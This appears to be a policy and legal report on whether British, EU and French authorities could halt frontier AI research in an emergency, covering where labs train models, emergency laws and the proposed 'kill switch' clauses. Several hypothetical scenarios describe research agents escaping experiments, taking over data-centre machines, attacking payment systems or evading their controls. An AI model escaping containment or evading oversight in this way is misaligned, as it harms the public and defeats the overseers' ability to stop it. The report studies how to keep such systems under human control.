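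This dependence makes the government reluctant to regulate. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing before release. He said the UK might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law alone. Constantin reported that officials also feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models.

The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right depends partly on how much companies value the British market and AISI's help. A developer might tolerate some regulation to keep free testing by government specialists, or it might delay its British release or share less with AISI. The government can't know in advance which it would choose.

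### Is any of them at the frontier?

Mistral arguably does frontier research because it can do every major step of building a large general-purpose model itself. It has about 300 scientists, its own cluster and a model that competes with the best open-weight coding models. It built this model with far fewer chips than its American competitors use, which suggests its researchers are very good. The 13,800 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel are more than three times as many as it used for Large 4, so its next model could be much stronger.

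Mistral is not at the frontier if the frontier means the most capable general-purpose models. Its Large 4 model was 32 points behind the leading model on the Intelligence Index and six points behind the best Chinese models with public weights. Mistral must also share its new chips with customers, while American laboratories are adding compute faster.

Among the newer companies, Black Forest Labs is at or near the frontier in image generation, and AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence employ some of the world's best-known AI researchers. If language models reach a limit, one of these companies could take the lead with another approach. But language models were still improving quickly in late 2026, and none of the four companies had released a general-purpose model that could compete with them.

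AISI works with frontier models, sometimes before their public release, but it doesn't train them or control their weights. That leaves Google DeepMind, which has an American owner, as the only frontier laboratory with headquarters in the EU or the UK.

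## Where are the computers that researchers in Europe use?

Researchers in Europe who work for American AI companies probably run most of their large experiments on machines in the United States. The companies don't publish where each experiment runs, but the largest known AI data centres are all in the United States, and researchers can use them remotely. Mistral, by contrast, has most of its machines in France, where it is based.

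### One experiment from a London desk

Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind in London wants to find the best learning rate for a small language model. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. DeepMind has a tool for running such experiments called XManager, which Andrew Chen demonstrated to outside users in *XManager* (2022).

The researcher writes the training code, then a short script that packages it with the other software it needs and lists the settings to try. In Chen's demonstration, the script combined two learning rates with two batch sizes (the number of examples processed in each training step), which made four jobs. The script also specifies where the jobs run, and the researcher can change a few lines to send the same training code to Google's public cloud or to Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's own clusters.

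The table follows the experiment from there.

| Step | Where it happens | Does it have to touch Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code and choose the settings | A laptop in London, often with the code on company servers elsewhere | Yes, while the researcher is there |
| Submit the jobs | From London over the network to the scheduler | Only for the moment of sending |
| Find free chips | The scheduler's own servers | No |
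| Train and score the models | A data centre with free chips | Only if those chips are in Britain |
| Save the new weights and records | Storage near the chips | Only if the chips are in Britain |
| Read the results | London | Yes, while the researcher is there |

The scores and graphs sent back to London are tiny compared with the training data and weights. The researcher may never download the new model.

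### How a scheduler chooses the data centre

A scheduler is a program that decides which jobs run on which chips. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the one at Meta, where tens of thousands of GPUs were spread over tens of regions, each a group of neighbouring data centres. Meta's researchers used to pick a region themselves, and many picked the same ones. In the most crowded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had.

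With MAST, Meta's job scheduler, researchers submit a job without choosing a region. Software in several regions works out how each region could run the job, and MAST picks the best plan. This brought the ratio of demand to supply in the most crowded region down to 0.98. A Meta researcher in Paris therefore doesn't need to know which country a job is running in.

The main obstacle is moving the training data. Connections between Meta's regions carry about a tenth as much data as those within a region, so copying a large dataset when a job arrives would take too long. MAST instead copies data between regions in the background and revises its plan every day. Some important jobs need the newest data and can run only in the region that produces it.

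### Why distance matters more to chips than to people

A signal from London to Google's data centres in Council Bluffs, Iowa, would take about 35 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight optical fibre. A person waiting for results would not notice this delay, but it could leave the chips in a large training run idle for much of the time, because they exchange updates constantly.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's training runs with 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, the delay between buildings was at most 85 microseconds in 99% of cases. That is about 400 times shorter than the trip to Iowa. Meta arranges the work so that only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings.

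These runs are nevertheless spreading out. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. It is now preparing to train models on millions of GPUs spread across regions that may be over 200 kilometres apart, because no single place can supply enough power.

Google DeepMind is working on a method for training models across much greater distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the method divides a training run among "islands" of chips, which work separately for long periods and exchange far less data than usual. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

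Douillard writes that this approach can use spare chips wherever they are, which would include Europe. But the test with a 12-billion-weight model ran only in the United States, and frontier models are far larger. For now, a European data centre is more useful for separate experiments, or for inference, than as a distant part of an American training run.

### Where does Google train Gemini?

Google has not disclosed which data centres it uses to train Gemini. It trains the models on chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and its technical reports describe the chips but not their locations. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google trained the largest of the first Gemini models on TPUs in multiple data centres. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google doesn't reveal how many locations it used.

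*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google linked several groups of 8,960 TPUs, again in multiple data centres, and coordinated them all from a single Python program. The systems have since grown. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google links TPUs across several data centres into one computing system.

Google's web pages about its data centres only slightly narrow down where Gemini is trained. Its list of sites doesn't identify the ones used for training. Google Cloud has a more detailed list of places where customers can rent TPUs, and in February 2026 the only European one was Eemshaven in the Netherlands. Eemshaven had the v5p, the type of chip Google used for Gemini 2.5, but so did sites in Iowa and Ohio.

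Google's newest type of TPU, Ironwood, was available only in Council Bluffs, Iowa. *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* states that Google trains its models on the newest generations of TPU. Together, these facts suggest that much of the recent Gemini training happened in the United States.

This evidence is weak because the rental list leaves out chips that Google keeps for itself. Waltham Cross, for example, is not on the list. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* estimates that one Google campus in Iowa has 339,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as Waltham Cross. But Epoch marks Google DeepMind's use of the Iowa campus as speculative, so the evidence that DeepMind uses it is no firmer than the evidence that it uses Waltham Cross.

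### The training sites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

More is public about the other three companies' main sites, partly because some are so large. Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres, including 15 in Texas, and the five largest are all in the United States. The table shows the four of those five that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta uses.

| Developer | Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
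| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Anthropic, with SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Meta | Prometheus, central Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |

The evidence is clearest for OpenAI, which trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. Its next very large site will be in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, with Oracle again owning the chips.

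Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. Besides its capacity at Amazon's and SpaceXAI's sites, it arranged to use Google's Ironwood chips, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Ironwood ready for general availability*. It has not disclosed which of these machines it used to train each Claude model.

Meta's Prometheus is a training cluster made up of many buildings. According to measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, one network joins permanent halls, large tents that Meta could put up quickly, and rented capacity nearby.

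Some research may still run on European chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't disclose how they divide experiments among their sites, whether their European staff use European machines, or where they keep copies of their model weights. A company could run its largest training jobs in Texas and thousands of small experiments in rented European data centres, and the experiments would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

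### A court case about where a model was trained

A British lawsuit shows how long it can take to establish where a company trained a model. In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright is territorial, so Getty had to prove that the training had happened in the UK. At first Getty inferred this from the location of Stability's employees, according to the law firm Freshfields.

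The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion grew out of research at two German universities. Stability gave Robin Rombach, who later co-founded Black Forest Labs, and another researcher remote access to a cluster of Amazon machines outside the UK. According to the law firm Bristows, Stability gave evidence that all the training machines were in two American data centres and that none of its British employees had worked on the training.

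Getty dropped this part of its case near the end of the trial in June 2025, almost two and a half years after it sued, because it had no evidence of training in the UK. The judge therefore made no finding about where the model was trained. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), she wrote that Getty might still have a case "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained".

A stop order would not depend on copyright law, but the government would still need to know where the computers were, and it might have only hours to find out. It could ask the company's staff in London, but they might not know which data centre the scheduler had chosen. The company's records would be the best source, but those might be abroad too.

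### Mistral's people and machines

France would have much less trouble finding Mistral's machines, because the company and the cluster that trained Large 4 are both in France. French authorities could cut the cluster's power and question the managers who control it.

The match isn't perfect, because Mistral has some staff in other countries and will soon have machines in Sweden. But Mistral would need to find new chips before it could resume large experiments, and the people looking for them would be subject to the same French order.

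### What an order to people or machines would stop

A British order would stop Google DeepMind's London staff from submitting new computing jobs, but jobs already running abroad would continue. Colleagues in California could take over fairly easily, because an XManager script records the code and settings an experiment needs. But they would lose the London team's judgement about what to try next.

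A shutdown order to a European data centre would stop its chips, but the model would survive in any copy kept elsewhere. Large training systems already keep copies to protect against breakdowns. While training the first Gemini models, Google kept several copies of the current model in the memory of different chips so that it could recover quickly if one was lost. Kurian told DCD that Google spread the training over several sites partly in case one had power problems, and a power cut ordered by a government would affect the software in much the same way as any other.

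Newer systems recover faster from failures. When some chips failed during the training of Gemini 2.5, the rest continued after a pause of tens of seconds, at about 97% of normal speed. Losing a whole data centre would slow a run far more than these local faults did. In Douillard's tests, training continued even after entire islands of chips failed, and the islands rejoined when they were working again.

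Smaller experiments can recover as well. Meta's jobs regularly save their progress, and its clusters are always full because researchers fill any spare capacity with low-priority experiments. If an order closed one of Meta's sites, the company could restart the important jobs in another region that had the data they needed, and suspend low-priority experiments there to make room. Meta would have less computing power overall, but it could choose to give up the experiments it valued least. Any data or saved progress stored only at the closed site would be harder to recover.

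### How automation shifts control from people to machines

In the London experiment, the first and last steps happen in Britain only because a person there writes the code and reads the results. A research agent can do both, and the chips it runs on may be in the same data centre as the experiment. If the agent also submits the next jobs, the research can go through many rounds without any step in London.

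Suppose a researcher in London started a 48-hour run, the longest that Chen and colleagues allowed, on Friday evening. If the government ordered all staff to stop work on Saturday morning, the agents could carry on until Sunday evening. If the chips were in Britain and the government cut their power instead, the experiments would stop immediately, and so would any agents running there.

People still matter in at least two ways. First, agents are weaker at judging which research directions are worth pursuing, so without human guidance they might waste more and more of their experiments. An order to staff would therefore slow the research after a delay, which would grow as agents became able to work alone for longer. Second, someone must have the authority to start agents, give them chips and shut them down. As agents do more of the research, this authority matters more than the number of researchers,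 and the people who hold it may not be in Europe.

A government can more reliably enforce an order against computers on its own territory, because a company can't ship a large cluster abroad and reconnect it before the order takes effect.

Automating AI research reduces Europe's power over American companies. Europe has a considerably larger share of Google DeepMind's researchers than of the world's AI compute, so British orders to staff could affect more of DeepMind's work today than orders to British data centres. Automation weakens the orders to staff first. By contrast, if agents took over Mistral's research, they would still run mostly on chips that French authorities could switch off.

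## What could emergency powers in the UK stop?

The British government has an emergency power broad enough to halt AI research in the UK. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary laws at very short notice. These could forbid researchers in London from working on a model, or order a data centre to switch off its chips. But they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, and they probably wouldn't bind a company in California.

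Parliament spent much of 2026 debating a second law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give ministers more specific powers over computer systems. Several MPs and peers tried to add a last-resort power to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an AI emergency. The government rejected the idea in September, and the Bill had not become law by 5 December 2026.

### When can ministers use the 2004 Act?

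Under section 19 of the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to the UK's security. A threat to human welfare must involve at least one listed harm, such as death, injury, damage to property, or disruption to health services, communications, transport or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI system attacking banks or hospital computers would qualify. The event can happen abroad, so an accident at a data centre in Texas would count if it seriously threatened the UK.

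Section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets three conditions for making emergency rules. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can duplicate an existing power if using it would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

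The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal decision on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make the regulations alone. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires whoever makes them to describe the emergency and declare that every provision is appropriate for dealing with it, that the regulations' effect is "in due proportion" to the emergency, and that they are compatible with human rights law.

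### What can emergency regulations do?

Emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions. They can prohibit specified activities, keep people out of a place, override existing laws, and take or destroy property with or without compensation. They can't conscript anyone, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. The maximum prison sentence they can set for disobeying them is three months.

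Parliament votes after the regulations take effect. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The two Houses can also agree to amend or cancel them. Approved regulations last up to 30 days. Ministers can then make new ones if the conditions still hold, but they need Parliament's approval each time.

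Thirty days is far longer than the 48-hour runs of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, but only about half the time Mistral took to train Large 4. Stopping a large training project for good would require several sets of regulations or a new Act.

Ministers have little experience with Part 2. They didn't use it during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act. Emergency changes to social care and the protection of children in care, for example, came from other legislation, according to *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide by the British Association of Social Workers.

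### Stopping a laboratory in London

Suppose research agents at an American company escape from an experiment and begin disrupting British payment systems. Ministers learn that a laboratory in London is running similar experiments and want to stop them that day.

Emergency regulations would avoid the problem that DeepMind Technologies doesn't employ Google DeepMind's researchers. Regulations are general law, so they could ban everyone in London from running a certain kind of experiment, regardless of employer.

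The regulations could also require people to act. Staff in London might have to hand over any model weights stored in Britain and, if their logins still worked, cancel jobs they had started on machines abroad.

The hardest part might be describing what has to stop. People can go to prison for breaking emergency regulations, so researchers must be able to tell from the wording which work is illegal. "Frontier AI research" is too vague. A limit based on the size of a training run would be clearer, but it would miss small experiments by agents, including the kind that went wrong. A ban on all experiments run by agents would also stop safety researchers from investigating the accident.

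Officials would have only hours to solve these problems, and their planning is at an early stage. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was taking the "first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) listed the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute among the bodies involved, but did not mention stopping research.

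### Switching off a British data centre

Emergency powers are easier to use against machines than against people. Regulations could order Google to shut down its data centre at Waltham Cross, give officials the power to enter, and require the electricity company to disconnect the site if Google refused. They could bind the building's owner, the chips' owner and the tenant at the same time, which would help where these are three different companies.

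A complete shutdown could do serious harm. As well as research, Waltham Cross may run services that businesses and hospitals need. If so, cutting the power could cause some of the disruption the government was trying to prevent.

An order to stop only research jobs would do less damage, but officials couldn't tell from outside which chips were doing research. They would have to trust Google's records or send in specialists to check them. The government could start with the narrower order and cut the power only if Google didn't cooperate.

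### Where would an order be open to challenge?

A company could ask the High Court to strike the regulations down. They count as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act even if they override an Act of Parliament, so judges can quash them. The 2004 Act also requires ministers to consider how important it is that the courts can hear such cases.

The government's case for using emergency powers would depend largely on how close the danger was. An attack already under way would clearly be an emergency. But if ministers feared that automated AI research might produce a dangerous model within a year, a court could doubt that an emergency was "about to occur". A warning from the AI Security Institute that a particular model had begun to evade its controls would help the government's case far more than a general forecast about the technology.

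The company could also argue that the order was disproportionate, either because a narrower measure would have worked or because a British shutdown achieves little if the same research continues in America. Human rights law protects companies' property as well as people's, so refusing compensation for confiscated chips would be risky even though the 2004 Act allows it.

Courts usually give ministers considerable freedom in matters of security. The Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the conditions hold, so judges would examine whether the minister had reasonable grounds for that view rather than substitute their own. A company would therefore have a poor chance of overturning a narrow order in the first days of a visible attack. Its chances would improve with each renewal, because the government would have had more time to consider alternatives and pass ordinary legislation.

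### Can a British order bind a company abroad?

British courts presume that Parliament does not intend its laws to govern what foreigners do abroad, unless an Act's wording or purpose clearly shows otherwise. The presumption partly reflects respect for other states' authority over their own territory, which is also the principle behind the limit on enforcement in the Lotus case.

The UK Supreme Court applied this presumption in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office, which handles major fraud and bribery cases, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American engineering company. In July 2017 a senior executive of the parent company came to London for a meeting, and investigators handed her a notice requiring the company to produce documents it held outside the UK. Disobeying such a notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

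The High Court upheld the notice because it thought the parent had a "sufficient connection" with the UK. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. KBR, Inc had never carried on business in the UK, and nothing in the 1987 Act used to issue the notice showed that Parliament had meant to reach such a company. The UK already had agreements for requesting evidence through foreign authorities, with safeguards that a direct demand would bypass. The judges also rejected the "sufficient connection" test because Parliament had not written it into the Act.

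KBR, Inc won even though it had a British subsidiary and its executive was in London when she received the notice. Similarly, handing a stop order to a visiting Google executive would not be enough to bind Google's American companies. But the Supreme Court accepted that the same power could make a British company produce documents it held overseas. By analogy, emergency regulations could require a laboratory's British subsidiary to stop any computing jobs it controlled in Texas.

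An American company that did business directly in Britain would have a weaker case than KBR, Inc did, because the court relied partly on that parent company's lack of business there. The government could also point out that emergency regulations can do anything an Act can, and that an Act can bind foreigners if it is clear enough.

A court would probably conclude that Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can't be used to halt a foreign company's research abroad. Regulations made under it must specify the parts or regions of the UK where they have effect. The Act separately allows them to cover the territorial sea, British fishing waters and the continental shelf, so Parliament evidently considered places beyond the coast and didn't include foreign countries.

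### What does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill cover?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. These apply to essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital companies, as a minister explained in the Lords debate of 14 July published by Westminster Brief. Operators must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents.

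The Bill would bring large data centres under these rules, using capacity as a rough measure of importance. As introduced, it set the threshold at 1 MW, or 10 MW for a data centre that serves only its owner. Waltham Cross would be well above both. Narayan told a committee of MPs in February that smaller data centres could still be covered if an essential service depended on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

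Clause 43 of the Bill is the closest the government has come to proposing a shutdown power of its own. It would let a minister give orders, called directions, to a regulated organisation when a compromise of its computer systems puts national security at risk. A direction could restrict the use of equipment, so a minister might be able to make a data centre operator disconnect some of its machines. As introduced, the Bill set the maximum fine for disobeying at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A fine of that size would worry a large company much more than the short prison sentences in the 2004 Act.

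But there must be a compromise, which UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) defines to include unauthorised access to a system and anything that affects its security or reliability. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment and taking over other machines in the data centre would count, but automated AI research that was going as the company intended would not, however dangerous ministers thought the resulting model might be.

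### The last-resort power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version of the last-resort power as new clause 12 in the Commons. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The press called it a "kill switch", as in Computer Weekly's headline *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres used or deployed. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) set three tests for using the power. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood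 of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

To prepare for a shutdown, data centre operators would have had to install any equipment it required, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have had to report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have asked the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

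These preparations are the main advantage over the 2004 Act, which gives ministers the legal power to order a shutdown but doesn't require anyone to practise one. The clause also had no 30-day limit.

MPs debated the Bill on 16 June and sent it to the Lords without Sobel's clause. They voted on at most three other proposals that day. The government won at least one of those votes, when MPs rejected a clause requiring a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

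Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, put forward a revised version for the Lords committee stage in September, with support from Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. His text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), differs from Sobel's in several ways that matter for AI research.

| | Sobel's version | Lord Clement-Jones's version |
|---|---|---|
| What a minister could shut down | Data centres, and AI systems they use or deploy | Data centres, and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
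| Could an unreleased research model trigger it? | Apparently not, because the AI system must be available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Yes, if the model was running in a data centre and caused the compromise |
| Who would have to prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and companies that deploy AI widely |
| Maximum prison sentence for failing to prepare | Not specified | Two years |

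The second row matters because laboratories often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Under Sobel's version, a research agent that escaped from a laboratory might not have counted as the cause of an emergency, since the public had no access to it. Lord Clement-Jones's version covered that case. But both versions required a compromise, so neither would have let a minister stop research merely because it was advancing too fast.

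Lord Clement-Jones's version also had no explicit rule about where an AI company had to be based. A minister could have tried to order an American company to shut down a chatbot that was popular in Britain but ran in Texas. The company would probably have cited the KBR judgment, and the government would have replied that the clause was written for systems that people in the UK use.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported peers' call for an AI kill switch on 7 September. The Cabinet Office rejected it four days later, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The Lords committee examining the Bill does not hold votes, so its members couldn't add the clause against the government's wishes at that stage.

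Earlier that month, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Restricting access could keep a dangerous model away from British users, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the developer from using it for research.

Other proposals from peers had the same limitation. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to let the AI Security Institute inspect frontier developers and suspend the deployment of unsafe systems. Baroness Kidron wanted the institute to check AI products for dangerous abilities, including some forms of self-improvement, before companies offered them in the UK. Her proposal would not have applied to a laboratory that kept a self-improving model to itself.

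### Directions about risky suppliers

The government made its own proposals in August, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). The proposed "vendor-related directions" would apply to organisations essential to the economy or daily life in the UK, and to companies that supply them with essential goods or services. A minister could order such an organisation to stop using a supplier's product, remove it or change how it is used.

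The minister could give the direction only if they considered that using the product creates, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. They would normally consult the organisation and the supplier first, unless doing so would harm national security.

The supplier can be anywhere in the world. If a British electricity company used an American AI system to manage its network, a minister could order the electricity company to disconnect it. The order would bind only the electricity company, so the British authorities wouldn't have to enforce anything in America. The government took a similar approach when it ordered British telecoms operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks.

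This power could lead an AI company to lose customers, but it would be a poor way to stop research because it concerns products that an essential organisation uses. A laboratory that rents chips in a British data centre is the data centre's customer, not its supplier, so a direction to the data centre about its suppliers wouldn't normally cover the laboratory's experiments.

Ministers would first need regulations specifying which organisations they can direct. Both Houses would normally have to approve these in advance. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. If the regulations were already in place, a minister could act much faster.

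### The October clause on AI incidents

In the 12 October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how to use the Bill to reduce the risk of AI cyberattacks and loss of control. Possible measures included reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

The government proposed a new clause a week later. Its stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

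Critics thought the clause went much further. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers could inspect the companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Smith also objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine such a broad power.

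The Bill could reach foreign companies through its category of "critical suppliers", businesses whose failure could disrupt an essential service. In Smith's example, an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, and the Bill could then cover the model's developer. It might also cover the developer of an open-weight model, even if another company had adapted the model.

The clause could reach well beyond Britain, as its critics say. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to so many organisations that at least one essential UK service is likely to depend on each of them. But the Bill, as introduced, let a regulator designate a developer as a critical supplier only if it supplied directly to an essential or digital service and its failure could have a significant impact on the country. A developer would be harder to cover if someone had downloaded its free model without a contract.

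A duty to accept inspections would also be hard to enforce in San Francisco except through a company's British subsidiary and customers, and ministers worry about losing access to American models. The clause might give the government earlier warning of an emergency by letting it inspect or test a model, but ministers would still need another power to order a company to stop research on it.

### Where the Bill stands

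The Bill had been in development for more than five years when a Lords committee warned in November that it still fell short of the security standards the country needed, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made changes of its own. The Lords were due to consider those on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can become law. Ministers would then have to make further regulations before using the powers over suppliers and AI incidents. If an AI emergency had happened in early December 2026, the government would have had to rely on the 2004 Act and other existing law.

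## What could emergency powers in the EU and its member states stop?

The closest thing the EU has to Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets ministers from the member states adopt crisis measures quickly. It could probably support a temporary ban on some AI research across the EU if the research was causing serious economic harm or was about to. But national governments would have to enforce the ban, and they also have faster emergency powers of their own. France could probably use its powers to halt most of Mistral's research within hours.

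### How Article 122 works

The first paragraph of Article 122 lets the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 governments, decide "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States" on "the measures appropriate to the economic situation" (European Union, 2012). The treaty gives the example of severe difficulties in the supply of products such as energy. The second paragraph lets the Council give financial help to a member state in trouble. The Council can use Article 122 only if the Commission proposes a measure.

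A measure under Article 122 TFEU needs the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*). Any 13 countries could block a measure, as could four that together have more than 35% of the population, but no single country has a veto. The European Parliament has no vote, though it can ask the Commission to justify its choice of Article 122 and can challenge the measure in court afterwards.

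The Council usually acts through a regulation, a law that applies directly to people and companies in every member state. EU law also covers some distant territories, such as the Azores, the Canary Islands and French Guiana. It doesn't generally apply in Greenland or the Faroe Islands, although both belong to the Kingdom of Denmark.

In October 2022, when gas was scarce and expensive, the Council used Article 122 to require member states to cut electricity consumption by 5% at peak hours. This is a partial precedent for ordering data centres to switch off machines, but each government could choose how to make the cut, and the regulation didn't ban any particular activity.

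### The Russian assets regulation

The closest precedent for an AI stop order is a regulation that the Council adopted in December 2025 to keep Russian state assets frozen. The EU first froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022. All 27 countries had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could have ended it (Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies [SIEPS], 2025). The Council removed that veto by using Article 122 for the new regulation.

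Euronews reported that the member states' ambassadors agreed to the plan the week after the Commission proposed it. The Council adopted the regulation the next day, 12 December, and it took effect two days later.

The main prohibition in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) is a single sentence banning any transfer of the assets. Much of the rest explains why the ban counts as an economic measure. The Council reasoned that Russia would use the money to continue its war and to step up sabotage and cyberattacks inside the EU. It expected these to disrupt businesses and raise governments' costs, so keeping the money frozen would protect the economy. The European Commission also said its proposal pursued objectives specific to economic stability.

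The Council could apply similar reasoning to AI. If research agents had escaped from an experiment, they might attack banks or power companies and damage the EU's economy. Stopping similar experiments would reduce that danger.

The Russian assets regulation, which the Commission reviews every year, applies until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. An AI order could similarly last until independent tests showed that developers could contain their agents.

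But freezing money is much easier than stopping research. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, held €185 billion of the €210 billion in frozen assets, so the Council mainly needed one institution to keep holding assets that were already frozen. An AI order would require many companies to stop ongoing work, at sites that governments haven't fully mapped.

### Could a halt to AI research be an economic measure?

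Lawyers disagree about how far Article 122 extends. The Council's legal service holds that measures under the first paragraph must be economic, because the article is in the treaty's chapter on economic policy. Mańko also cites the head of the Commission's legal service, who, writing privately, takes a broader view and would include non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A halt to AI research would easily meet the broader test, since it would leave expensive data centres idle. Under the narrower test, the Council would need to show that the halt was meant to protect the economy.

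Whether an emergency measure's main purpose was economic or security would depend on the emergency. If AI agents were already disrupting payments, the economic purpose would be obvious. If the Commission instead feared that automated research would soon produce a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the main purpose would be security. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) objects to the Russian assets regulation on similar grounds, arguing that its main purpose is foreign policy and that the Council therefore exceeded its powers.

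The Council's legal service also thinks that Article 122 is only for emergencies and that measures under it must be temporary. *The non-emergency economic policy competence in Article 122(1) TFEU* challenges the idea that it is an emergency power. If the paper is right, the Council might be able to act against a slower danger without first proving an emergency.

The Council could also adopt rules before a crisis. Mańko describes two permanent regulations under Article 122, one on emergency support and the other on medical supplies, whose special measures take effect only in a crisis. A similar regulation for AI could specify which experiments a stop order covers and which national authority switches off the machines. It would face the same legal objections, but the Council could deal with them before an emergency.

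The cost of a halt would fall mainly on the few countries with large AI companies or data centres. The Council would have to consider this, because the treaty's reference to solidarity is binding. It couldn't compensate those countries under the first paragraph of Article 122, but it could use the second to help a government in serious financial difficulty.

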